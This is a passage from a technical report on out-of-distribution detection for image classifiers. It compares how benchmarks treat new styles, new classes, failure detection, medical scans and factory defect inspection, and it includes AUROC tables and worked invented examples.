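In the 2026 paper, altered images of known classes, including renditions and sketches, count as ID, and ordinary photographs of new classes count as OOD. Existing detectors reached AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.690. The paper's own detector, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached about 0.80. Most of the existing detectors' scores are higher than those Yang and colleagues measured on renditions, but the ID images here also include ordinary photographs, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

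Results on driving scenes are similar. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares networks trained only on ImageNet with models trained on broader data. The ImageNet networks were competitive at detecting covariate shifts such as fog and rain, but clearly worse at detecting unexpected objects. Broader training seems to help most with new objects, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' advice to pretrain on many classes.

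The ranking of detectors may also change with the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the OOD images were close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that, like ViM, measure the part of an image's features outside the main directions of the training features. ViM's lack of gain on ImageNet-OOD may therefore not carry over to transformers. But the study's OOD images come from other datasets, so differences in style could again explain part of the transformer result.

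## Known classes in a new style: sketches, corruptions and renditions

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found with ImageNet-OOD that newer detectors respond more strongly to a painting of a familiar object than to a photograph of an unfamiliar one. They consider this a fault, which is right only if a familiar object in a new style should count as in-distribution (ID).

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cars receives a pencil sketch of a dog. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want the detector to accept it. They argue that treating the sketch as out-of-distribution (OOD) contradicts machine learning's aim of generalising beyond the training data. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, want a detector to flag new styles as well as new classes, because either can make a network fail silently. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection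 Is Not All You Need* implies that the detector should flag the sketch only if the classifier gets it wrong.

Long and colleagues' classifiers correctly labelled most familiar objects in clip art but few in doodles, which makes either of the first two answers hard to apply to every style. A detector that accepted all the doodles would pass on mostly wrong labels, and one that rejected all the clip art would discard mostly correct ones.

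### Hsu's two-by-two design

To separate class from style, Hsu and colleagues split DomainNet's 345 classes into group A (173 classes) and group B (172) and trained a network only on photographs of group A.

| | Known class (A) | New class (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | In-distribution | Semantic shift |
| Sketch | Covariate shift | Both shifts |

They repeated the bottom row with infographics and with doodles, and compared every OOD set with ordinary photographs of group A. They tuned none of their four detectors on OOD images. Three of the detectors were MSP, the modified softmax score of Liang and colleagues, and a Mahalanobis detector that adds up distances from several layers.

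The fourth, DeConf-C, was their own. It relies on a variable $d$ that records whether an image is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier takes for granted that it is, so its class probabilities are

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a strange image has a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution and 0.09 of being an in-distribution dog. The classifier then gives "dog" a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%. DeConf-C computes each logit as a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$ and uses the largest $h_i$ as its score. Hsu and colleagues hope that $h_i$ will behave like the 0.09 in this example, but they concede that the structure encourages this without guaranteeing it.

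| OOD images | MSP | Modified softmax | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.536 | 0.698 |
| Sketches, known classes | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 0.845 |
| Sketches, new classes | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.604 | 0.891 |
| Infographics, known classes | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Infographics, new classes | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.909 |
| Doodles, known classes | 0.788 | 0.964 | 0.674 | 0.969 |
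| Doodles, new classes | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.661 | 0.974 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude from these AUROCs that a new class alone is hardest to detect, a new style alone is easier, and both together are easiest. The order is clear for DeConf-C, but for MSP a photograph of a new class is about as hard to detect as a sketch of a known one.

DeConf-C looks much better than MSP if sketches count as OOD, but worse if they don't. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary group A photographs, DeConf-C rejected 83% of the doodles of known classes, while MSP rejected 21%. For photographs of new classes, the rates were 14% and 15%. Someone who wants only new classes flagged would get more false alarms from DeConf-C than from MSP, and slightly fewer detections.

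Hsu and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about when a model should reject an input. They write that it should avoid predicting anything for a new class, but should reject a "low confidence prediction" for a known class in a new form. By that description, the model could accept a sketch that it confidently labels "dog". But their single variable $d$ covers both kinds of shift, and their tests count every sketch as OOD.

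### Does a new class matter once the style has changed?

The same design can test whether detectors respond to a new class when the image's style is also unfamiliar. In Hsu and colleagues' results, switching from known to new classes raised MSP's AUROC by 6.3 points on sketches but only 1.7 on doodles.

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the design to clip art and paintings, and tests detectors that use no labels. The table adds four detectors to those described earlier. SSD learns its own features and measures Mahalanobis distances in them, and MKD trains one network to imitate another. DDV fits a density to compressed representations of the images, and MHRot predicts which transformation, such as a rotation, produced an image. The last column gives the change in AUROC points from known to new classes, averaged over all five styles.

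| Detector | Sketches, known | Sketches, new | Paintings, known | Paintings, new | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCL | 0.547 | 0.589 | 0.724 | 0.755 | +1.6 |
| SSD | 0.689 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 0.833 | +3.4 |
| MKD | 0.472 | 0.473 | 0.686 | 0.704 | −1.0 |
| DDV | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.520 | 0.594 | +2.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.691 | 0.737 | 0.797 | 0.850 | +2.4 |
| MHRot | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.554 | 0.570 | +1.0 |
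| Glow | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.666 | 0.670 | −1.2 |
| Glow, corrected by compressed size | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.557 | +0.8 |
| Glow, corrected by general images | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.416 | 0.416 | +1.8 |
| CFlow | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.576 | 0.0 |
| MahaAD (ResNet-101) | 0.642 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.692 | +0.4 |
| MahaAD (EfficientNet) | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.775 | +2.7 |

The new classes raised the AUROC in 40 of the 60 comparisons, and the average gain across all 60 was 1.2 points. Style affected the AUROC much more. With known classes, MSCL's AUROC ranged from 0.338 on doodles to 0.724 on paintings.

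New classes made the most difference in paintings, 2.9 points on average, and hardly any in doodles. A painting usually keeps enough colour and shading for a network to recognise the object, so a new kind of object can still affect the score. A doodle of a dog is a few lines on a white background, and a network trained on photographs may barely distinguish it from a doodle of a bicycle.

Doorenbos and colleagues also ran the tests with infographics as the training images. The average gain from new classes was 0.7 points, or only 0.2 without DDV. With 5,000 images in each OOD set, a difference that small is probably due to chance.

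All this fits the training-invariant view. The training images are all photographs, so their style is constant, but they span 173 classes, so a new class breaks no simple invariant. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore don't count photographs of new classes as OOD and left them out, so their results don't show how well these detectors find a new class in a familiar style. When Hsu and colleagues tested this, their Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.536, but it used a different network and class labels, so the score is a rough guide at best.

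### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu based a test, full-spectrum OOD detection, on their answer. Its ID side includes ordinary test images and covariate-shifted images of the known classes, and its OOD side has near-OOD and far-OOD sets. An ideal detector accepts every ID image and rejects every OOD image.

One of their benchmarks uses a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The shifted ID images are handwritten digits from USPS and house numbers from SVHN. All the definitions made house numbers OOD for a CIFAR-10 model, but here they are in-distribution because the task is to read digits. The near-OOD sets are notMNIST, which contains printed letters, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing. The far-OOD sets contain textures, scenes and photographs of objects.

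Another benchmark uses CIFAR-10 as the training set. Its shifted images are ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes and corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets include digits, clothing and textures. A third benchmark uses chest X-rays.

Their detector, SEM, is meant to ignore style. It assumes that an image's features $x$ consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and an independent non-semantic part $x_n$, much as Ren and colleagues separated objects from background:

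$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

A high value suggests that the image is ID. The density $p(x)$ comes from the network's final features. Yang, Zhou and Liu use the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer as $x_n$, because statistics from early layers mostly reflect style. They model both densities with Gaussian mixtures and fine-tune the network so that $p(x_n)$ separates familiar from unfamiliar styles more sharply.

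Some invented numbers show why this could work, and how it can go wrong.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| House number | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| Printed letter | −16 | −4 | −12 |
| Texture | −30 | −22 | −8 |

By $\log p(x)$ alone, the house number looks stranger than the letter. SEM corrects this by removing the drop in $\log p(x)$ caused by the house number's unusual style. But a threshold of −9 would also accept the texture. The overall density $p(x)$ and the style density $p(x_n)$ come from different layers, so a strange style can lower $p(x_n)$ more than $p(x)$, which makes the image's score more normal.

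The actual AUROCs on the full-spectrum tests were as follows.

| Test | MSP | Modified softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near-OOD | 0.361 | 0.338 | 0.316 | 0.698 | 0.885 |
| Digits, far-OOD | 0.549 | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.675 | 0.697 |
| Objects, near-OOD | 0.716 | 0.612 | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| Objects, far-OOD | 0.723 | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.784 |

The older detectors had done very well on digits when the tests contained no shifted ones. Energy had separated notMNIST from MNIST with an AUROC of 0.997, which fell to 0.255 once the house numbers and USPS digits joined the ID side. The full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average:

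$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

MNIST supplies 10,000 of the 45,330 ID test images, so $w$ is 0.22. If both AUROCs come from the same network, $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is about 0.045. Energy would then rank a printed letter as more normal than a shifted digit about 95% of the time.

Style statistics alone were enough for the older test, which had no shifted digits. Using only $p(x_n)$ as the score separated MNIST from notMNIST with an AUROC of 0.998 and from CIFAR-10 with over 0.999. Ahmed and Courville exposed the same weakness with three Gaussians, but here it affects near-OOD sets too.

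Cancelling style explains less of SEM's advantage than its formula suggests. On the digits, $p(x)$ alone reached an AUROC of 0.873 on near-OOD images, and dividing by $p(x_n)$ added only about 0.01. The division helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.697. Without shifted digits in the test, though, SEM's AUROC on textures was 0.773, while energy scored 0.999, as one would expect if a strange style can raise an image's in-distribution score.

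House numbers also make up 57% of the ID test images for the digits, so the results mostly show how detectors treat house numbers. A small network trained only on white handwritten digits against a black background probably misreads many of them. Under the full-spectrum test, accepting a house number is a success even if the network misreads it.

*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) objects that these benchmarks are small and missing from the official repository, and instead uses the larger ones in *OpenOOD v1.5*. To build those, Zhang and colleagues kept the usual OOD sets for ImageNet and added three kinds of shifted image to the ID side. They took 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, covering 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also used the renditions in ImageNet-R and the photographs in ImageNet-V2,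 a newly collected test set for the same classes. Because the OOD sets stay the same, any change in a detector's result comes from the added ID images. They report that full-spectrum detection was a significant challenge for every approach they tested.

The full-spectrum test combines new styles with known classes, but a new class can also appear in a new style. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) addresses this case. Its method tries to learn separate representations of an object's class and its style, and trains on artificial outliers made by blending images of different classes.

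### Flagging only the mistakes

Failure detection depends only on whether the classifier's label is wrong, so it doesn't require deciding whether a sketch is in-distribution. Every image from a new class counts as a failure because no available label is correct. A sketch of a known class, like an ordinary photograph of one, counts only if the classifier mislabels it.

In an invented example, a dog-or-car classifier receives five images, and the score is $1 - \text{MSP}$.

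| Image | Score | New class | New class or style | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph, labelled "dog" | 0.01 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Dog photograph, labelled "car" | 0.45 | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Dog sketch, labelled "dog" | 0.20 | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Dog sketch, labelled "car" | 0.49 | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Bicycle photograph, labelled "car" | 0.40 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

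The bicycle scores higher than two of the other four images, so the AUROC for new classes is 0.50. If new styles also count, four of six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. The AUROC for wrong labels is 1, because all three images with wrong labels score higher than both images with correct ones.

I chose the numbers to favour MSP, but there is a reason to expect something similar in practice. If a classifier's stated probabilities were accurate for each image, the probability of a wrong label would be exactly

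$$P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

If a classifier's probabilities were perfectly accurate, no score could rank its failures better than maximum softmax probability (MSP). Real probabilities are less accurate, especially on new classes, where the classifier is always wrong however confident it is. But for familiar classes, MSP at least estimates the right quantity, which is the probability that the prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it for finding misclassified images as well as OOD ones.

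The main objection to defining out-of-distribution detection as failure detection, which Viviers and colleagues also raise, is that the definition depends on one model. If someone retrains the classifier and it now labels the second sketch "dog", the sketch moves from "flag" to "accept", although neither the image nor the task has changed. Detectors are also hard to compare under this definition, because the images a detector should flag differ between classifiers that make different mistakes.

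Failure detection seems right for a monitor attached to one deployed classifier, since its users care about the errors that this classifier makes. They should still worry about lucky guesses. A two-class classifier that guessed at random on sketches would label about half of them correctly, and failure detection would accept those images. Someone who wants to know whether the system is operating outside the conditions it was tested in would want a warning about all the sketches.

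Failure detection has a more basic problem as a definition of OOD, because a classifier can also fail on images from the training distribution. The second photograph in the table might just be a hard example from that distribution. Calling it out-of-distribution because the classifier got it wrong changes the term's meaning. Failure detection is a sensible goal, and often a better one than OOD detection, but it doesn't determine which images are OOD.

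### Can one classifier generalise and detect?

The full-spectrum goal assumes that a classifier can assign high confidence to a sketch of a dog and low confidence to a bicycle. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that these aims conflict under common training methods.

They tested outlier exposure and similar existing training methods. These methods made more mistakes on covariate-shifted images than a normally trained classifier did, and some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. Li and colleagues had seen a similar loss.

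Their explanation is that lessons learned from new classes carry over to known classes that look unusual. For $K$ training classes, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ be the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and equal probabilities for every class. It is smallest, at $\log K$, when the classifier is completely unsure. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the classification loss for shifted images of known classes:

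$$\text{loss}_{\text{shifted}} \geq C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} - \log K\right]^{1/2} - 2d$$

The expectation is over test images of new classes, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the two distributions and the set of possible classifiers. $d$ measures how differently these classifiers can behave on the shifted images and on the new classes. For each pair of classifiers, the predicted probabilities disagree by some amount on each distribution, and $d$ is the largest difference between those two amounts over all pairs.

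With ten classes, $\log K$ is about 2.3. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ averages 2.8, the middle term subtracts 1 from the bound. If training lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ to 2.3, the middle term becomes zero and the lowest possible loss on shifted images rises by 1. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that energy-based detectors trained by gradient descent to separate outliers from ID images have a similar problem.

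The bound matters only if $d$ is small. They argue that it is, because new classes are so diverse that some of their images will resemble shifted images of known classes. But $d$ compares averages over whole distributions, so a few similar images don't make it small.

The theorem is also about loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and nine other classes less than 0.1 each has a high loss on an image of a dog, about 1.2, but still labels it correctly. So the theorem alone doesn't explain the 15% drop, though a network pushed towards equal probabilities probably needs less noise to change its answer.

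Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, which separates uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to from uncertainty that arises because the image comes from a distribution unlike the training data. Training uses the second kind to detect new classes and keeps it apart from the uncertainty that affects classification. They report that this gave state-of-the-art detection without the loss of accuracy on shifted images.

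Some results in *OpenOOD v1.5* also suggest that the conflict isn't inevitable. AugMix, which trains classifiers on blends of several altered copies of each photograph, was designed to help them cope with shifted images. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, it raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.760 to 0.775 and that of ASH, which removes activations, from 0.782 to 0.822. It also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that such methods helped on the full-spectrum tests as well.

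Not every method of this kind helped. StyleAugment, which trains on images repainted in other styles, lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.810 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy also fell by three points, so the network may have learned the classes less well.

A post-hoc detector leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, but it can still undo the benefit of good generalisation by rejecting sketches that the classifier labelled correctly.

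### Reporting the type of shift

Hsu and colleagues thought that a single variable could handle both kinds of shift, even though it couldn't distinguish them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that this isn't enough, because different shifts need different responses. An operator might clean up a noisy image, discard a corrupted one, and retrain the model if a new class keeps appearing.

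In the invented example from the start of the report, the sketch scored 0.40 and one of the bicycles scored 0.45. A threshold of 0.35 flags both, but you can't tell from the scores that the sketch is a known class in a new style and the bicycle is a new class. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues found the same problem with real detectors. They used several CIFAR-10 detectors to score flipped CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarially altered ones, butterflies and handwritten digits. These were easy to separate from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the scores of the different OOD types overlapped heavily, and classifiers did much worse at identifying the type from the score.

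They also prove that the problem affects any single score $\phi(x)$. Suppose that, over some range of scores, many different training images share each score. One can then make some of those images more common and others rarer without changing how often the score occurs. Doing this in two different ways gives two new distributions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, with

$$\phi(X)\ \text{distributed identically under}\ P,\ Q_1\ \text{and}\ Q_2$$

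No test based on $\phi$ alone can tell them apart, or tell either of them from the training distribution $P$.

The proof is sound, but it isn't specific to one-number scores. The same construction works for a list of ten scores if different images can share all ten. The proof also shows only that some pair of distributions is indistinguishable, and sketches and bicycles may not be such a pair. The overlapping scores are better evidence for the practical point.

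Their detector, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained on the ID images. It adds noise to a test image, removes it step by step, and compares the result with the original using several measures at many noise levels. One measure responds mainly to structure and another to perceived similarity. With a model trained on butterflies, the structural measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out butterflies from ordinary ones. The perceptual measure changed differently across noise levels for CIFAR images than for partly blacked-out butterflies. DISC keeps these measurements as a list instead of adding them up. Jaziri and colleagues report that it matches or beats leading detectors at ordinary OOD detection and can also classify the type of shift.

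For the sketch, a detector output such as "known class, new style" would be more useful than a yes or no. The same detector could then serve a shop that accepts drawings and a laboratory that wants to know about any change in its images. According to *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021), detecting a change of style is a neglected problem because most work on new styles tries to adapt the model to them.

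A system can label a shift by type only if someone has supplied examples of that type or named the groups the system finds. Jaziri and colleagues treat each corruption and each dataset as a separate type, so they can tell flipped photographs from blacked-out ones without deciding which differences are semantic, but someone must still define the classes before a detector can report "new class".

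## Medical scans and factory parts

Hospitals and factories have procedures for images that nobody can judge, and the right procedure depends on what went wrong. Suppose a classifier was trained to find ten lung conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital. It might receive a badly blurred X-ray, an X-ray from a different machine, or one that shows an eleventh condition.

The blurred X-ray still has a correct label, so it is in-distribution (ID) under the new-class definition. The clinic would still want the detector to flag it, but only if the blur could hide the disease. Ideally, the flag would come while the patient is still in the room, so a technician can retake the X-ray. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task ill-posed even though the list of labels hasn't changed, and states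 that no universal boundary separates them.

Repeating the X-ray doesn't help if the machine is different, because every X-ray from that machine will look unusual. The clinic needs to be warned once that nobody has tested the classifier on this machine. Someone can then run the test and turn the warning off if the classifier is accurate enough. The image file often records which machine produced it, so a detector is most useful when that record is missing or when a familiar machine starts to behave differently.

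The eleventh condition makes every available label wrong, so the X-ray should go to a specialist.

The clinic therefore wants the detector to flag unseen diseases, unreadable scans and, at least at first, scans from a new machine. The new-class definition covers only the unseen diseases.

### Unrelated images, bad images and unseen diseases

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, divided out-of-distribution (OOD) images into three categories by cause. The first is images unrelated to the task, such as a photograph of a cat or an X-ray of a wrist. The second is incorrectly prepared images, such as those with poor contrast or taken from the wrong angle, along with images affected by a change in how the hospital acquires them, such as a new machine. The third is correctly taken images that are missing from the training data because of how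 people selected it, such as images of an unseen disease.

The categories can overlap in practice. In the chest X-ray tests, the second category includes X-rays of children, which may have been taken correctly. They could equally well belong in the third category, because the training data left out children.

The benchmark used frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph-node tissue. For the frontal X-rays, the classifier learned ten conditions, and the unseen conditions were an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung. Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on some OOD sets and tested it on others from the same category. For example, they might set a detector's threshold using X-rays with nodules, then test the detector on the other three unseen conditions.

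Many detectors were good at detecting unrelated and badly prepared images, except on the tissue slides. But on both kinds of chest X-ray, no detector was significantly more accurate than random guessing at finding unseen diseases, even when tuned on another unseen disease. Cao and colleagues warned users of diagnostic tools to remain vigilant, since images very close to the training data could still give unexpected results.

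Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) criticise this benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* for using natural photographs, which have limited relevance in a hospital, and for often relying on a single OOD dataset. These criticisms don't affect the result for unseen diseases, which came from real chest X-rays and four conditions.

### A new scanner or a new tumour

*OpenMIBOOD* tests 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets, including whether they can tell images with covariate shift from ordinary in-distribution images. Gutbrod and colleagues accept that a classifier should ideally work on shifted images, but they argue that detecting the shift may be more realistic because privacy rules often limit the training data.

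One of its three benchmarks uses microscope images of tumour tissue. The classifier labels each small patch as showing a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. Some test images show the same type of tumour under a different scanner, some show a different type under the same scanner, and others differ in both tumour type and imaging conditions.

Another benchmark uses video of gallbladder operations, where the classifier identifies the surgical instrument. Burning tissue produces smoke, but the instrument is still clearly distinguishable in the "medium smoke" frames, unlike in the "heavy smoke" frames.

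The table gives AUROCs for three detectors. MDSEns adds up Mahalanobis distances from all the network's layers, with a learned weight for each layer. ViM and MSP are the same detectors as in the ImageNet-OOD tests.

| Test images | MDSEns | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tumour, new scanner (two sets) | 0.986, 0.998 | 0.590, 0.605 | 0.517, 0.550 |
| New tumour, same scanner (two sets) | 0.715, 0.738 | 0.620, 0.507 | 0.602, 0.537 |
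| New tumour, new imaging conditions (five sets) | 0.990–0.997 | 0.611–0.691 | 0.518–0.589 |
| Medium smoke | 0.457 | 0.636 | 0.238 |
| Heavy smoke | 0.844 | 0.811 | 0.403 |
| New instruments, other videos | 0.967 | 0.684 | 0.617 |

MDSEns came first overall, but the tumour results show that it mainly detects the scanner. Its AUROC drops from nearly 1 to just over 0.7 when the tumour changes and the scanner doesn't. Gutbrod and colleagues give the same explanation and mark its results as potentially misleading. Of the 24 detectors, only MDSEns uses the early layers, which respond to edges and colours. It also learned its layer weights from examples of both ID and OOD images, which a clinic might not have.

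A clinic that bought MDSEns because of its average score could therefore get a detector that is very good at flagging images from new scanners but mediocre at flagging new tumours. The other two detectors are poor at both.

Gutbrod and colleagues call a new tumour type a semantic shift, but one of the three labels is still correct for a dividing cell in a new tumour. The strict new-class definition therefore counts all the tumour images as ID. Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately depart from this definition and count a dataset as near-OOD if it differs enough from the training data that one could reasonably expect the classifier to be unreliable. By this rule, a CT scan is near-OOD for a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, even if the patient and diagnosis are the same.

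This rule seems sensible for a hospital, but it is closer to failure detection than to either the new-class or the statistical definition, and it requires someone to judge in advance where the classifier will fail. Other medical benchmarks define OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses "near-OOD" only for unseen classes within one dataset, such as diseased scans after training on healthy ones, and treats a different type of imaging as far-OOD.

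An AUROC of 0.238 means that MSP usually ranks a frame with medium smoke as more normal than a clear one. Part of the reason may be how Gutbrod and colleagues split the videos. The clear test frames come from an operation that was not used in training, while four of the five operations that supply the smoky test frames also supplied clear frames for training. The smoky frames may therefore resemble the training frames in everything except the smoke, and this resemblance would lower the AUROC of any detector.

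Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke often covers parts of the picture without an instrument, and that a network trained to name instruments mostly ignores those parts. They expect smoke to matter more if the task were to name organs. MDSEns scores low on medium smoke and fairly high on heavy smoke, which is roughly right for a surgeon who wants the instrument named, though the benchmark counts both kinds of frame as images to detect.

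New instruments can make a classifier more confident. One classifier's confidence averaged 79% on ordinary frames it labelled "grasper" and 94% on robotic instruments from another dataset that it gave the same label.

In the third benchmark, a network learns to tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. ViM averages 0.988 on a new scanner and a new type of MRI scan, and 0.984 on scans that show strokes or tumours and on CT scans. Gutbrod and colleagues matched the type of scan for the strokes and tumours, but those scans come from other research collections and were probably made on different machines, so these figures don't show that ViM can detect a stroke.

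### Looking for disease after training on healthy scans

A detector can learn only from healthy scans, instead of learning ten diseases and looking for an eleventh. A diseased scan should then lack a property that all the training scans share, which is health. Disease is also a new class if the classes are "healthy" and "diseased". Both definitions therefore classify diseased scans as OOD.

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes five tests of this kind. One trains on 4,261 healthy chest X-rays. The other four train on 25,809 photographs of healthy retinas and test on four severity levels of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. Two further tests use artificially corrupted images as the OOD set, one with chest X-rays and one with cross-sectional scans of the retina. The table gives AUROCs for MahaAD, nearest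 neighbours and Glow's raw likelihood.

| OOD images | MahaAD | Nearest neighbours | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted retinal scans | 0.987 | 0.941 | 0.623 |
| Corrupted chest X-rays | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.498 |
| Diseased chest X-rays | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.650 |
| Retinopathy, level 1 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.522 |
| Retinopathy, level 2 | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.475 |
| Retinopathy, level 3 | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.547 |
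| Retinopathy, level 4 | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.595 |

MahaAD detects corrupted scans almost perfectly but fails to detect the mildest retinopathy (level 1). No detector tested on level 1 scored above 0.544. Retinopathy stands in here for a disease that nobody anticipated. A clinic wouldn't use an OOD detector to diagnose retinopathy itself, since it could train a classifier on labelled examples.

A likely reason is size, because the early signs of retinopathy are tiny. MahaAD averages each feature map over the whole image, and averaging dilutes a small change. If a feature's average follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in healthy images, and a change shifts every image's average by $\Delta$, a detector that uses only this feature has

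$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example, a feature map has 400 positions, and a small spot raises the value at one of them by 8. The average rises by only 0.02. If healthy retinas have a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the AUROC is 0.56. A corruption that raises every position by just 0.5 has an AUROC above 0.999.

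So a detector can be very sensitive to a change that a doctor could still read the scan through, yet miss one that matters to the patient. A test that mixed corrupted and diseased scans would hide this, because the average score would still be respectable.

Cao and colleagues also tested chest X-rays from the same source. They found unseen diseases undetectable after training on ten conditions, whereas MahaAD reached an AUROC of 0.842 after training on healthy patients only. The invariant account predicts this difference, because health is no longer constant once the training set contains ten diseases. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different detectors and diseases, and Cao and colleagues reported accuracy at a threshold instead of AUROC.

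### A cracked bottle is still a bottle

In factory inspection, the kind of object never changes. The standard test is MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs. It covers ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five kinds of surface, such as leather and wood (*Multi-AD*, 2026). The 73 types of defect include scratches, stains, cracks and missing parts. Each category is a separate problem with between 60 (toothbrushes) and 391 (hazelnuts) training images, all free of defects (*Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 2026).

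A detector trained on bottles has one training class. A cracked bottle is still a bottle, so under the new-class definition there is nothing to detect. The mathematics of the earlier detectors breaks down too. With a single class, the softmax gives

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}} = 1$$

for every image, so MSP can't rank any bottle as stranger than another. The Semantic Difference Space of Long and colleagues has no dimensions at all when there is only one class. *OpenOOD* states that methods for OOD detection and open-set recognition are "not applicable to MVTec-AD".

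Training one classifier on all fifteen categories would supply some classes, but the correct label for a cracked bottle would still be "bottle", and training would not reward the network for detecting cracks.

Detectors that look for departures from the training images do well. In the tests by Doorenbos and colleagues, the average AUROC over the fifteen categories was 0.944 for MahaAD and 0.957 for CFlow. MahaAD's scores ranged from 0.786 on screws to 1.000 on tiles. Even Glow's raw likelihood averaged 0.820, far above its near-chance results when one kind of object is normal and the rest are OOD, but it scored 0.983 on wire grids and only 0.318 on screws.

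Many factory defects are as small and local as early retinopathy, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Factory parts are made to be the same, and their photographs are aligned, so the features probably vary much less from one good part to the next. If $\sigma$ in the invented example is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the AUROC for the same spot is 0.92.

Newer detectors track where each feature occurs. *MambaADv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same feature value can be normal in one place and anomalous in another. A dark hole, for example, belongs in the centre of a metal nut but not on its rim. The detector learns to reconstruct the features of normal images and flags the places where the reconstruction fails. A single model covers many categories, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results on six datasets, including MVTec AD.

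### Scratches and lighting

If factories defined OOD by image statistics, they would get unwanted alarms whenever a lamp dimmed, so the success of these detectors is not enough reason to adopt that definition.

MVTec AD 2, a harder successor to MVTec AD, has eight categories photographed under several lighting conditions. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in a competition based on the dataset, describes lighting changes as altering an object's appearance without affecting its semantic structure. A change in lighting can alter nearly every pixel, while a scratch alters only a few. Neither changes the kind of object, but the factory's detector should flag the scratch and ignore the lighting. No rule based only on the object's class, or only on the size of the pixel change, can do both.

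The invariant account also has trouble here. If every training photograph has the same lighting, the lighting is an invariant, so a good part under a dim lamp counts as OOD. As with the coloured cones, the remedy is to add variety to the training set, in this case by including good parts under different lighting.

Lighting changes hurt some detectors badly. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the AU-PRO of MSFlow, a flow-based detector, fell by 51.1% when the test images had mixed lighting. AU-PRO measures how well a detector marks the defective regions of an image.

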